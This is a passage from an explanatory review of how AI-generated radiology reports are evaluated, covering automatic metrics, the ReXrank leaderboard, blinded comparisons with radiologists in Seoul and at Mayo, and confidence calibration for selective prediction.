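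When a hospital receives a generated draft, the radiologist has not yet written a report to compare it with. Schwartz and colleagues developed RadRef, a metric that compares the draft with the X-ray instead.

For each of 69 findings, RadRef asks a multimodal model, MedGemma, two opposite questions: whether the finding is present and whether the chest is free of it. Averaging the results cancels out any tendency to answer "yes". A second model describes the film five times, and repeated mentions of a finding can raise its estimated probability, q. A language model then checks what the draft states about each finding:

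- If the draft reports the finding, it earns q − 0.75.
- If the draft rules the finding out, it earns 0.25 − q.
- If the draft does not mention the finding, it earns 0.

RadRef gives more weight to findings that are relevant to the indication and to which MedGemma assigns high confidence. Finally, it divides the total score by the highest score possible for a report on that film.

In one example, MedGemma estimated a probability of 0.80 for an effusion and 0.36 for a widened mediastinum (the central part of the chest). The report by Microsoft's MAIRA-2 omitted the effusion and described a widened mediastinum, so it missed a gain of 0.05 and lost 0.39 before weighting. Its final score was 0.04, compared with 0.20 for the radiologist's report.

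Schwartz and colleagues compared pairs of reports on the same film in ReXVal. RadRef gave the better score to the report with fewer errors in 73.1% of pairs, GREEN in 73.9% and CRIMSON in 76.9%. These percentages exclude ties, and RadRef gave the two reports different scores in only 61.8% of pairs. If a tie counts as half right, RadRef's figure falls to 64.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

RadRef's best results were on omissions. In a further test on 100 films, each with a radiologist's report and a generated one, its τ with the radiologists' counts of omissions was 0.30, compared with 0.39 between the two radiologists.

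RadRef does not check side, severity or change over time, so it would not detect Model A's mistake. It also depends on how well MedGemma interprets the X-ray. If MedGemma misses a nodule and the draft omits it, the draft's score does not drop. The model that wrote the draft may well miss the same nodules, especially if both models were trained on the same X-rays. RadRef could help a hospital monitor its drafts or decide which to check first, but a good score is not evidence that a particular draft is safe.

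### Scores that depend on the reference's wording

Two radiologists can describe the same image differently, and most metrics give a model a better score when its style matches the reference report. Banerjee and colleagues tested this with 240 reports from hospitals in six countries. They used GPT-4 to rewrite each report in the style of MIMIC-CXR and then add errors. They scored each altered report against both the original and the rewritten version without errors. At every hospital, six of the seven metrics gave better scores when the styles matched. The exception was a version of FineRadScore that uses GPT-4.

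With the original reports as references, BLEU-2 tended to give higher scores to reports in which the experts found more errors. Its correlations with the expert scores were negative at all six hospitals, ranging from −0.20 to −0.48, while those for FineRadScore ranged from 0.34 to 0.60. The exact figures are uncertain because only two doctors did the expert scoring, and each scored a different half of the reports.

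Jeong and colleagues showed that the wording of reference reports can also change which model scores highest. They had a language model rewrite reference reports in up to 12 ways, such as shortening the normal findings or using broader anatomical terms. Radiologists checked 480 of the rewritten reports and judged that 98.8% would lead to the same care as the originals. The researchers then scored nine models against both the original and rewritten reports.

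The open model Libra had a significantly better RadCliQ score than CheXOne, another open model, when their reports were compared with the original MIMIC-CXR references. When the same reports were compared with 12 rewritten versions of those references, CheXOne was significantly better in six, Libra was better in two, and four were ties.

Individual scores can change even more. In one case, a generated report missed a granuloma (a small, usually harmless scar) but correctly described the normal findings. Its GREEN score was 0.833, which is what five matches and one significant error would give. When the reference summarised the normal findings in a single phrase, GREEN no longer counted any matches, and the score fell to 0. CRIMSON was the most stable metric overall, partly because it ignores normal findings.

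### The ReXrank Challenge

Developers used to test their models on different sets of chest X-rays, which made the results hard to compare. *ReXrank* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public leaderboard that scores every model on the same X-rays with the same eight metrics. The ReXrank Challenge ran from December 2024 to March 2025. *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 24 models, 16 already on the leaderboard and eight newly submitted. The main test set was a private part of ReXGradient, with 10,000 examinations from 67 sites in the United States. The models wrote only the findings section of each report.

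Which model came first depended on the metric. MedVersa and MAIRA-2 tied for the best FineRadScore. MoERad-IU had the best RadCliQ and RadGraph F1 scores but came sixth on FineRadScore.

The models did far better on normal films than on abnormal ones. MAIRA-2 did best on normal films, where 92.0% of its reports had no significant error, compared with 42.0% on abnormal films. MedVersa did best on abnormal films, with 43.3%. By a stricter measure, 11.7% of MedVersa's reports on abnormal films and 10.8% of MAIRA-2's had no "actionable" error.

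Even MAIRA-2's 92% on normal films is less impressive than it seems, because a program that ignored the image and always described a normal chest would do at least as well on those films, while failing most abnormal ones. The remaining 8% also matters, because a significant error about a healthy patient is often an invented disease.

The gap makes a single overall score misleading. If 70% of a hospital's films are normal, then at MAIRA-2's rates 77% of its reports would have no significant error. If only 30% are normal, as might happen in an intensive care unit, the figure falls to 57%, even though the model's accuracy on each kind of film is unchanged.

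Some of the gap comes from the test itself. A model has more to describe on an abnormal film, and a single significant error fails the report. Reference reports also mention changes since earlier scans, which the models did not always receive. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and the risk of penalising valid observations that the radiologist did not make. The true share of acceptable reports on abnormal films may therefore be higher than 43%, but these automatic scores cannot measure how much higher.

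### Differences between hospitals

Rankings also differed between hospitals. Zhang and colleagues ranked the 24 models separately at 30 of the sites. MAIRA-2 was the most consistent and came first at eight. MedVersa came first at several sites but 17th, 19th and 20th at three others. CXRMate, another open model, came first at three sites and 21st at one.

Hospitals differ in their patients, their X-ray machines and how their radiologists write. Chance probably contributed too, since the 67 sites supplied an average of only about 150 examinations each. The models' scores were also close. The top 18 all scored between 0.451 and 0.475 on the scale used for the overall ranking (1/FineRadScore), so a small change in score could move a model many places, and a fall from first to 20th is not necessarily a large fall in quality.

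Differences in scores between whole collections of X-rays are harder to attribute to chance. MoERad-IU had the highest BLEU score of any model (0.277) on IU X-ray, a public collection from Indiana University, but it scored 0.064 on MIMIC-CXR. Zhang and colleagues found that models generally did best on X-rays from the collection they were trained on. A hospital choosing a model would learn more from testing it on a few hundred of the hospital's own X-rays, including many abnormal ones, than from the model's leaderboard rank.

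### Results since the challenge

The challenge closed in March 2025, and several of its 24 models date from 2023. Newer models score higher. Microsoft's *UniRG* reports that UniRG-CXR ranked first on ReXrank on 22 January 2026. Its 1/RadCliQ score on ReXGradient was more than 50% above the previous best.

Much of that lead may reflect how Microsoft trained UniRG-CXR. The training rewards included BERTScore, a comparison of CheXbert labels, and RadGraph F1, weighted as in RadCliQ. Microsoft also trained the model on 140,000 other examinations from ReXGradient, which would help it learn how those radiologists write. When four radiologists counted errors in reports on films from another collection, they found an average of 2.49 per report for UniRG-CXR, 2.58 for GPT-5 and 3.11 for MedVersa. UniRG-CXR therefore made about 20% fewer errors than MedVersa, a much smaller improvement than 50%. Microsoft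 calls the model a research prototype, not validated for clinical use.

Which version of Harrison.Rad 1.5 ranks higher depends on the scoring method. Mall and colleagues tested the basic and extended versions on ReXGradient with two forms of the company's own score for findings and diagnoses. The basic version scored higher on the standard form (49.7% to 43.1%), but the extended version scored higher when a language model was the judge (73.0% to 68.9%).

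The more recent *RadMatch* compared ten chest X-ray models and 13 CT models with a fixed report that describes a normal patient whatever the scan shows. On MIMIC-CXR, this normal template had an average of 2.53 significant errors per report. Three models did significantly better, and the best, CheXagent-2, averaged 2.08. No model correctly conveyed more than 49% of the significant findings in the radiologists' reports. Across three X-ray collections, models beat the template in only six of 30 comparisons.

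CT models did worse, leaving significantly more errors than the template in 38 of 41 comparisons, because they reported more false findings than true ones. Some of the apparently false findings might be real abnormalities that the radiologist left out, but on the two collections where the developers checked, even the most favourable result would match the template only if at least 43% of them were acceptable. Others are clearly wrong. For example, a model called Merlin reported a hysterectomy in 84% of one set of abdominal scans, and in 86% of those where the radiologist had described a prostate.

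## Blinded comparisons with radiologists' reports

Automatic metrics score a model's report by how closely it matches the radiologist's, so they cannot show that the model's report is better. A blinded reader study can show this by having other radiologists view the image and rate both reports without knowing who wrote which. The ratings also show how often radiologists' everyday reports contain errors.

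### The Seoul emergency department study

Lim and colleagues used this method to compare five models with the radiologists of Seoul National University Hospital. The study included 478 adults who came to the emergency department with fever or symptoms such as breathlessness, cough or chest pain, and who had a chest X-ray and a CT scan on the same day. For each X-ray, three chest radiologists rated the original report and one from each model, in random order. They judged the reports against the X-ray, not the CT, and did not know the source of each report. This produced 1,434 ratings for each source.

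| Reports by | Median words | RADPEER 3b | RADPEER 2b or 3b | Acceptable as is | Acceptable as is or after minor edits | Hallucination | Clear language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 5 | 13.9% | 30.3% | 43.5% | 74.3% | 0.1% | 78.1% |
| AIRead | 10 | 5.3% | 20.3% | 58.2% | 84.5% | 0.3% | 82.9% |
| MedGemma | 275 | 16.8% | 27.9% | 42.9% | 71.4% | 5.4% | 69.7% |
| MAIRA-2 | 19 | 24.5% | 36.8% | 37.3% | 65.6% | 17.4% | 78.4% |
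| MedVersa | 46 | 25.9% | 38.4% | 39.7% | 63.7% | 12.3% | 88.4% |
| Lingshu | 32 | 43.0% | 57.1% | 25.3% | 41.1% | 11.0% | 88.0% |

A score of 3b marks an unacceptable and clinically significant miss. AIRead, from the Korean company Soombit.ai, received this score at well under half the radiologists' rate, and raters accepted more of its reports than of the radiologists'. The other four models received it more often than the radiologists, although MedGemma's rate was close to theirs.

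Clear writing was a poor guide to accuracy. MedVersa and Lingshu wrote the clearest reports, but Lingshu's 3b rate was three times the radiologists'. MedGemma showed the opposite pattern. Its reports missed little because they listed so many possibilities. For the X-ray of the 26-year-old man with a large pneumothorax, its report listed tumour, infection, fluid and consolidation as things the collapsed lung might be, which a doctor would struggle to act on.

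The three raters often disagreed. Lim and colleagues report a kappa of 0.07 for 3b scores on AIRead's reports, barely above chance, and 0.21 for those on the radiologists' reports, though kappa tends to be low when a score is rare. Despite the disagreement, AIRead's lead does not depend on one harsh or lenient rater. The published figures for unanimous agreement imply that at least two of the three raters gave a 3b to between 3 and 9 of AIRead's 478 reports, and to between 22 and 64 of the radiologists'.

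Inexperience among the radiologists does not explain the result either. Residents wrote about three-quarters of the original reports, and 13.3% of the ratings of their reports were 3b. For reports by board-certified radiologists, 15.8% of the ratings were 3b, compared with 4.4% for AIRead on the same X-rays. But these specialists were under unusual pressure, because Korean trainees had gone on strike in early 2024 and the specialists had to cover the emergency department on top of their normal duties.

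AIRead's advantage over radiologists was largest among older patients. Among patients aged 65 and over, radiologists had a 3b rate of 17.7% and AIRead had a rate of 5.7%. Among younger patients, the rates were 9.3% and 4.8%. The difference in this younger group was not statistically significant on the stricter measure, which also counts 2b scores.

### Checking the reports against CT

The ratings depend on what three radiologists could see on an X-ray. For a more independent test, Lim and colleagues used a program to extract the findings from each report and compared them with the same-day CT. For each finding, the table gives the share of patients who had it whose report mentioned it.

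| Finding on CT | Patients | Radiologists | AIRead | MedGemma | MAIRA-2 | MedVersa | Lingshu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 257 | 61% | 78% | 77% | 51% | 39% | 16% |
| Pleural effusion | 202 | 43% | 68% | 72% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Nodule or mass | 112 | 21% | 37% | 27% | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| Enlarged heart | 75 | 21% | 87% | 73% | 72% | 69% | 87% |
| Pneumothorax | 9 | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
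| Aortic aneurysm | 7 | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

AIRead found more abnormalities than the radiologists, but it also raised more false alarms. It reported an opacity in 65 of the 221 patients who had none, compared with 33 for the radiologists. It reported a nodule or mass correctly in 41 patients and wrongly in 46, so fewer than half of its nodule or mass reports were right. The radiologists reported one correctly in 23 patients and wrongly in 11.

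The sum of sensitivity and specificity is a rough measure of skill. Guessing scores 100, and over-reporting does not raise the score. For opacities, AIRead scores 148 and the radiologists 146, so nearly all of its apparent advantage comes from reporting opacities more often. For effusions, AIRead scores 160 and the radiologists 141, so its reports conveyed more accurately whether an effusion was present.

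The radiologists may have seen findings that they did not report, since their reports had a median length of five words and left out a great deal. One patient was a 74-year-old woman with opacities mainly in the right lung and signs of fluid on both sides. The radiologist's report described the opacities but not the fluid. A radiologist may overlook a small effusion, or may see it and consider it unimportant beside obvious pneumonia, and the program counts both as misses. The radiologists' low figure for enlarged hearts, 16 of 75, is probably due largely to their habit of leaving out findings they considered unimportant. Leaving out a nodule is harder to defend, even where brief reports are customary.

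All these figures also include findings that only CT can show. However, models have had trouble with nodules outside Seoul too. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* describes another test of six multimodal models, in which the best found 27% of the nodules and the worst found one of 154.

### How far the Seoul result extends

One of the five authors works for Soombit.ai, and the three raters were also authors. Blinding limits the influence of such interests on individual ratings, but not on the choice of patients, competitors and measures.

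Blinding was also incomplete, because MedGemma's reports were easy to recognise at 275 words, compared with five for the Korean radiologists' reports. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their raters may favour the short reports that are standard in Korea, and that one rater consistently marked down MedGemma's language. AIRead was trained on about 14 million X-rays, many of them from 11 large Korean hospitals, and its reports were the closest in length to the originals. Raters could therefore have preferred its style without knowing which reports it had written. Style should matter less for 3b scores, which concern missed findings, than for acceptability.

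The study was a poor test of the four open models at their best. Lim and colleagues did not tune them on local reports, and they used a small version of MedGemma with the prompt "Describe this X-ray". MAIRA-2 can use a side view, an earlier X-ray and the patient's history, but they left those inputs blank and did not give such information to the other models that could accept it. The 16.8–43.0% range of 3b rates therefore shows how these models perform when a hospital runs them as downloaded on a single X-ray.

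AIRead had no history or earlier scans either, while the radiologists had the patient's record, and some may have finalised their reports after seeing the CT. Both advantages would make AIRead's lead more impressive. But the researchers also removed the 19 patients whose original reports compared their scans with earlier ones, so the study does not test whether AIRead can recognise change between scans, which is a large part of a radiologist's work in hospital.

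Finally, every patient was ill enough for a doctor to order a CT, and only 16% of the scans were normal. Among healthier patients, AIRead would have fewer findings to catch and more chances to raise false alarms, so its lead could shrink or disappear.

### MAIRA-X at the Mayo Clinic

Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic gave their model, MAIRA-X, the information that the Seoul models lacked. It receives the current front and side views, an earlier X-ray with its report, and the indication. Its developers trained it on Mayo's archive of 3.1 million chest X-ray examinations.

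In *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*, Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested an AI system for chest X-ray reporting on 600 examinations from 2023. Half reflected the mix of patients expected in hospital use, and the other half were all of patients with at least one line or tube, such as a catheter or a breathing tube. Nine radiologists took part. Two senior radiologists and one resident checked each report against the images, without knowing whether the AI or a radiologist had written it, and corrected any errors.

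| Share of reports | Original | MAIRA-X |
|---|---|---|
| At least one critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| At least one critical error, after senior review | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| At least one omission | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| At least one error within a sentence | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| No changes needed | 84.5% | 79.4% |

A critical error was one that could endanger the patient or lead to the wrong care. MAIRA-X's reports were about one and a half times as likely as the originals to contain a critical error, and they averaged about twice as many such errors (0.06 per report against 0.03). Sharma and colleagues call the two rates of critical errors comparable, but the difference of 1.7 percentage points (before rounding) is statistically significant. In a hospital network that reads 100,000 chest X-rays a year, that gap would add about 1,700 reports with critical errors.

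The second row comes from a further check. Only one of the three reviewers had flagged more than 80% of the errors, so the three most senior radiologists re-examined every report with a suspected critical error and decided by majority. They dismissed many of the errors, including a larger share of those in the original reports than of those in MAIRA-X's. After this check, MAIRA-X's error rate was more than two and a half times the radiologists'. The absolute gap was about the same as before, but the relative gap was larger.

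Most of MAIRA-X's extra errors were omissions, which are harder to notice than wrong statements because a doctor who reads only the report sees no sign that a finding is missing.

MAIRA-X also scored well on identifying the type of tube, but much worse than the radiologists on reporting that one was misplaced. The report matters most in these cases, because someone has to move the tube. Only 8.4% of the lines and tubes in Mayo's reports were misplaced, so the model had relatively few examples to learn from, even though its developers included those examinations twice in training.

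Generated reports can be hard to judge because radiologists disagree about what an image shows. In one case, MAIRA-X generated a report stating that a new neck catheter ended where it should, in the large vein above the heart. One radiologist agreed, a second placed the tip in a different vein, and a third saw it looping back up into the neck. The second and third radiologists both graded the model's sentence a critical error, although they disagreed with each other about where the tip was.

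The MAIRA-X study has a better human baseline than the Seoul study, because reviewers needed to change fewer than one in six of the original reports. But MAIRA-X was trained on Mayo's X-rays and reports and tested at Mayo, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform at other hospitals.

### Earlier chest X-ray comparisons

The claim that generated reports match radiologists' predates both studies. MedTech Dive describes research at Northwestern University in which generated reports on 500 emergency X-rays were as good as those of the hospital's own radiologists and better than those of a remote reporting service.

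In a larger comparison, *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model*, Hong, Ham and colleagues (2025) tested an early version of AIRead on 2,145 X-rays from public collections and hospitals. Four radiologists each rated three reports per X-ray, one from each source, giving 8,580 ratings per source. A report counted as acceptable if the rater would have signed it without changes.

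| Ratings | Radiologists | Early AIRead | GPT-4 with vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable without changes | 73.3% | 70.5% | 29.6% |
| Missed a finding | 17.8% | 18.5% | – |
| Reported a false finding | 9.7% | 11.3% | – |

The rows on missed and false findings come from Huang and colleagues, who point out that the 8,580 ratings are not independent. Four ratings of one X-ray provide less information than one rating of each of four X-rays, so the result is less precise than it would be with 8,580 independent ratings.

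Raters ranked the model's report best of the three in 60.0% of cases, even though they accepted slightly more of the radiologists' reports and found fewer mistakes in them. A rater may prefer a fuller or better-organised report and still want to correct it before signing.

The early version of AIRead therefore did slightly worse than radiologists, and the later version did much better. The model has probably improved, but the comparison also changed. The Seoul raters judged only 43.5% of the radiologists' reports acceptable as they stood, compared with 73.3% here. Either the Seoul radiologists' reports were worse, the raters were stricter, or both.

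Preference and safety also diverged for Flamingo-CXR, the Google model tested in *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models*. According to Huang and colleagues, at least half of the raters judged its reports equal to or better than the clinicians' in 77.7% of cases in one collection and 56.1% in another. This threshold is lenient, because a report can pass it even if half of the raters consider it worse. Sharma and colleagues report that 18% of Flamingo-CXR's reports on one of the collections, MIMIC-CXR, had at least one critical error, over ten percentage points more than the clinicians' reports. They present MAIRA-X's rate of 4.6% as a large improvement, which it probably is, but the two figures come from different hospitals and different raters.

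In a more recent study across several care settings, summarised by ReachMD, chest radiologists found 88.4% of generated reports and 89.2% of radiologists' reports acceptable. The generated reports were more sensitive and less specific for abnormalities that needed follow-up, as AIRead's were in Seoul. Despite the similar acceptance rates, most of the chest radiologists surveyed did not consider the generated reports reliable enough to replace those of radiologists.

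### Harrison.Rad and its competitors

Harrison.ai's evidence includes two evaluations by outside radiologists, but both concern its earlier model, Harrison.Rad 1. Mall and colleagues describe a study in which radiologists from three institutions, two in the United States and one in Seoul, chose between reports from several models. Every radiologist chose Harrison.Rad 1 most often, between 39.2% and 66.5% of the time. It also invented content least often, in 5.7% of reports. Gemini 2.5 did so in 10.8% of its reports and MAIRA-2 in 19.3%. The worst was MedRAX, a system in which a language model controls other programs, at 53.8%.

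The other evaluation included radiologists' reports and was less favorable to Harrison.Rad 1. In the 2025 Healthcare AI Challenge, run by the hospital group Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology, 113 participants made 2,840 evaluations of reports on 117 cases. They judged reports by Harrison.Rad 1, which comfortably led its competitors, clinically acceptable 65.4% of the time, compared with 79.6% for radiologists' reports.

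The company's measurements of Harrison.Rad 1.5 come mainly from automatic scoring. The model answered 82.0% of multiple-choice questions about diagnosis correctly, compared with 79.3% for the larger MedGemma and 77.6% for GPT-5.4. Its lead was wider in telling normal X-rays from abnormal ones (82.8% against 70.6% for GPT-5.4), but GPT-5.4 was better at naming the correct side. A language model wrote the questions and their wrong options, so some may contain textual clues like those that let a text-only model do well on ReXVQA.

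On mammograms, the extended version scored 77.8% on the company's own measure and the larger MedGemma 67.6%. The basic version scored lower than both, at 64.9%, so specialised training does not guarantee a higher score on every kind of image.

Mall and colleagues also show an X-ray of a fractured scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. The extended version of Harrison.Rad 1.5 identified the fracture. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each described a soft-tissue mass that was not the problem, and Claude Opus 4.7 reported a fracture of a different bone. These three answers were fluent but inconsistent with one another. Because the developer chose the example, it cannot show how often this happens.

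The mock exam allows a rough comparison with people. Between 40% and 59% of human candidates pass the older format at their first attempt, while Harrison.Rad 1.5 passed 24% of its mock papers. In an earlier simulation, Harrison.Rad 1 averaged 51.4 marks out of 60, below the pass mark of 54. Mall and colleagues contrast this average with scores below 50% for every other model.

### CT and MRI

These results are all for plain X-rays, apart from the mammograms. Success on chest X-rays does not carry over to CT or MRI scans, which contain far more images in which a model can miss something. Med-Gemini's reports were much worse on CT than on X-rays, and the CT models in *RadMatch* mostly did worse than a fixed normal report.

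Huang and colleagues found 11 studies of CT and related scans and 10 of MRI. They also singled out 21 studies, of all image types, whose results had a clear clinical meaning. Seven of these concerned CT or MRI. The model wrote the report from the scan itself in only one of the seven, on brain CT, and worked from findings or other text in the other six. In the brain CT study, readers tried to tell generated reports from human ones, and 49 of 66 passed as human. This tests style, though, so a report written like a radiologist's would pass even if it described the wrong patient's brain.

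*Can AI write reports like a radiologist* (Zanardo, Albano and colleagues, 2026) compared 104 lower-back MRI reports by radiologists with 21 by ChatGPT-4o. The title is misleading, because the model never saw a scan. The researchers gave it invented clinical scenarios that included the findings and asked it to write them up. The raters had no images either, so they could judge only whether a report seemed complete, coherent and clear.

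Even on this easier task, a radiologist and two residents scored the radiologists' reports higher than ChatGPT's on everything except the description of the scanning technique, which all three rated poorly in both sets of reports. The radiologist's median score for the impression was 4 out of 5 for the human reports and 2 for ChatGPT's. A family doctor and an orthopaedic surgeon also found the human reports easier to understand.

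Zanardo and colleagues found no false statements in ChatGPT's reports, but this is weak evidence of reliability because the model was given the findings in advance. The study also shows that blinding can fail, since the surgeon correctly identified 19 of the 21 generated reports and the radiologist identified 14. Raters who recognise a machine's writing may score it lower for that reason, or higher because it is better than they expected.

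### The systematic review

Huang and colleagues reviewed 101 peer-reviewed studies published up to May 2026 and judged 15 to be at moderate risk of bias, 72 at high risk and 14 at serious risk.

Huang and colleagues had hoped to combine results statistically but could not do so for any outcome, because pooling requires at least two studies with similar tasks, similar definitions of error and usable published counts. Some studies counted reports, while others counted ratings. Some assessed whether a report was acceptable, and others assessed which report was better. Only 36 of the 101 studies reported any clinically relevant outcome, and just six of the 21 selected studies contributed results on safety. Huang and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence very low for acceptance, preference, safety and workload.

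A very low rating means that better studies could easily change the answer, not that the models are bad. The reviewers also assessed most of the studies with a checklist they had devised themselves, which had not been formally validated. It rated 54 of 68 studies "high", so it does little to separate better studies from worse ones. The search ended before the Seoul study appeared, and the reviewers excluded preprints, so the newest models are underrepresented.

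On the checklist, 61 of those 68 studies had a high risk of bias from poor or unclear blinding, and 59 had a high or serious risk that test cases had leaked into training or that the validation was not independent. All 68 handled failed outputs inadequately.

Leakage and the exclusion of failed reports deserve the most concern, because both make the model look better than it is. Leakage lets a model score well on X-rays it has already seen, and many studies draw on the same few public collections. If a model produces 100 reports, of which 70 are acceptable and five are unusable, researchers who discard the five will report an acceptance rate of 74% instead of 70%. In a hospital, those five patients would still need a report. Poor blinding can bias results in either direction, since raters may be prejudiced for or against a machine.

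A weak human baseline can matter as much as any of these. It changes the conclusion people draw from the model's error rate, but not the error rate itself.

### Radiologists' own error rates

The studies differ widely on how often radiologists are wrong. In each row of this table, the same raters or panels judged both kinds of report.

| Study and measure | Radiologists' reports | Model's reports |
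|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues: 3b score | 13.9% | 5.3% (AIRead) |
| Sharma and colleagues: critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Sharma and colleagues: any error | 15.4% | 20.6% |
| Hong and colleagues: not acceptable without changes | 26.7% | 29.5% |
| Healthcare AI Challenge: not clinically acceptable | 20.4% | 34.6% |
| Study described by ReachMD: not acceptable | 10.8% | 11.6% |

The radiologists' rate of serious errors was 13.9% in Seoul and 3.0% at Mayo, though the definitions and patients differed and the Seoul reports were much shorter. How good AIRead's rate of 5.3% looks therefore depends on which group of radiologists it is compared with.

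### Whether the best systems match radiologists

There is a serious case that specialised models' reports match radiologists' reports, at least for chest X-rays. In three comparisons, a specialised model was within three percentage points of radiologists on rates of acceptance or critical errors. In the Seoul study, AIRead did better than the radiologists on both measures, although it had less information than they did, and it was still ahead when the raters' judgements were combined by majority vote. Comparison with same-day CT confirmed that its reports conveyed more of the disease that was present. This evidence is imperfect, but the radiologists' reports in the same studies also contained many errors.

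Other comparisons favor the radiologists. At Mayo, their original reports needed the fewest changes, significantly more of the model's reports had critical errors, and the difference remained after review by senior radiologists. In the Healthcare AI Challenge, the gap between the models and the radiologists was large. The only clear result in a model's favor comes from a study at one hospital, and one of its authors worked for the model's maker. In that study, the model also made about twice as many false reports of opacities as the radiologists and four times as many of nodules.

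Radiologists disagree about whether AI can report chest X-rays on its own. In *AI and Chest X-Rays*, published by the Radiological Society of North America, Saurabh Jha of the University of Pennsylvania argues that it can, because doctors no longer rely on these X-rays for diagnosis. His argument might hold for a routine check on a patient who will have a CT anyway, but it poorly fits a family doctor's patient with a cough, whose X-ray may be the only scan. In an informal poll, 68.4% of respondents sided with Jha's opponent, who considers current models too unreliable.

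Eun Kyoung Hong, who led the 8,580-rating study, told RSNA that models are good at drafting reports but not ready to sign them. She pointed to a comparison of four models in which acceptability ranged from 28% to 67%. Because a hospital buys a specific model, this spread is a reason to test each product rather than reject them all.

The evidence indicates that a few specialised models now write chest X-ray reports of about the same overall quality as routine ones, and sometimes better, but it does not establish that these reports are as safe. Only nine of the Seoul patients had a pneumothorax. AIRead and the radiologists each reported seven of the nine, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for AIRead's sensitivity runs from 40% to 97%. Hong and colleagues had 190 pneumothorax cases, and an early version of AIRead found 95.3% of them. However, their reference standard was what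 radiologists had marked, so a pneumothorax that the radiologists missed would not have counted against the model.

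## Whether a model knows when it may be wrong

A model that makes serious errors in 5% of its reports could still work alone on some patients if a hospital could tell which reports were likely to be wrong. The usual proposal is to attach a confidence score to each answer. Software accepts the answers that score above a threshold and passes the other cases to a radiologist. This works only if the model's scores are lower when it is wrong.

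### Calibration, coverage and selective risk

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. To measure the mismatch, researchers sort answers into groups with similar confidence and add up the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (group's share of all answers × |group's accuracy − group's average confidence|)

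Two other measures describe what happens at a particular threshold:

coverage = answers accepted ÷ all cases

selective risk = wrong answers accepted ÷ answers accepted

Suppose a model reads 100 scans and gets 20 of them wrong:

| Confidence | Scans | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| 85% | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 12 |

With a threshold of 90%, the software accepts 40 answers, 2 of them wrong. Coverage is 40% and selective risk is 5%. Lowering the threshold to 80% raises coverage to 70%, but 8 of the 70 accepted answers are now wrong, a selective risk of 11.4%.

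This model is well calibrated. Only the middle group is off, by five points, so the calibration error is 1.5 points. But the confidence score also has to separate right answers from wrong ones, and a well-calibrated score may not. A model that gave all 100 scans a confidence of 80% would be perfectly calibrated, but any threshold would accept either every answer or none. AUROC measures this separation as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the model in the example has 0.74.

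The selective risk of 5% is also imprecise, since two errors in 40 answers are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15% (the upper 95% confidence limit). Like any simple error rate, selective risk counts trivial and dangerous errors equally.

### Where the confidence score comes from

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. This can be done with any chatbot, but the confidence it states is usually too high. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, 2026) tested three families of models and found that they stayed overconfident regardless of their size or how the prompt asked for confidence. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), MedGemma hardly ever chose "none of the above", even when the image was missing or irrelevant.

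Software can instead estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. This requires no extra computation, although some commercial services do not provide these probabilities. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) points out that they apply to the wording and not to the diagnosis. A model may divide its probability between "small left effusion" and "a little fluid at the left base", so each phrase looks doubtful even if the model would report fluid every time.

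Running the model several times gets around this. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) describes a system that writes several reports on the same chest X-ray and groups them by meaning. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of reports in each group, the disagreement is:

semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

The entropy across a model's reports on the same X-ray is 0 if all the reports agree and 0.69 if they split evenly into two groups. Calculating it requires several runs per X-ray, and agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. A model that has learned "no pneumothorax" as a stock phrase may repeat it in every report.

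The last common method is a probe, a small program trained to predict from the model's internal vectors whether its answer is right. A probe requires access to those vectors and a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) compared nine versions of these methods on five general-purpose open models, using three sets of questions about medical images. The probes had been trained on everyday photographs. With the five models' answers pooled, no method had an AUROC above 0.70 on any set.

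Khanmohammadi and colleagues then measured how many answers software could accept while keeping selective risk, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, below a limit, with an allowance for chance. With one threshold for all five models and a limit of 20%, the best method could accept 11.5% of answers about X-rays, CT and MRI scans, and none about pathology slides. With separate thresholds, the three most accurate models could each answer about half of the questions on scans. The researchers chose the 20% limit only as an illustration, and one wrong answer in five is far too many for most medical uses. At a limit of 10%, the highest coverage for any single model was about 27%, and at 5%, no model could answer any questions.

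A hospital can improve on this by marking some of its own cases. With 1,000 marked questions on scans, training a new probe on half and setting the threshold with the other half raised shared coverage from 6.8% to 37.6%. With only 500, however, training a new probe left too few cases to set a reliable threshold for one model, which could then answer 5.1% of questions, compared with 48.7% with the old probe.

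When the researchers made no allowance for chance and picked the lowest threshold that met the 20% limit on the marked cases, the error rate on new questions exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 trials. With the allowance, it exceeded 20% in 1 of 210 trials. The guarantee still applies only to questions like those the hospital marked, so a new scanner or a different mix of patients could invalidate it.

A probe may also learn which questions are easy instead of which answers are right. A program given only the text of each question and the benchmark's labels for it had an AUROC of 0.79 on the questions about scans, compared with 0.70 for the best probe trained on photographs. A confidence score based only on that information would be the same for a clear X-ray and a blurred one if the question didn't change.

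### Radiology's Last Exam

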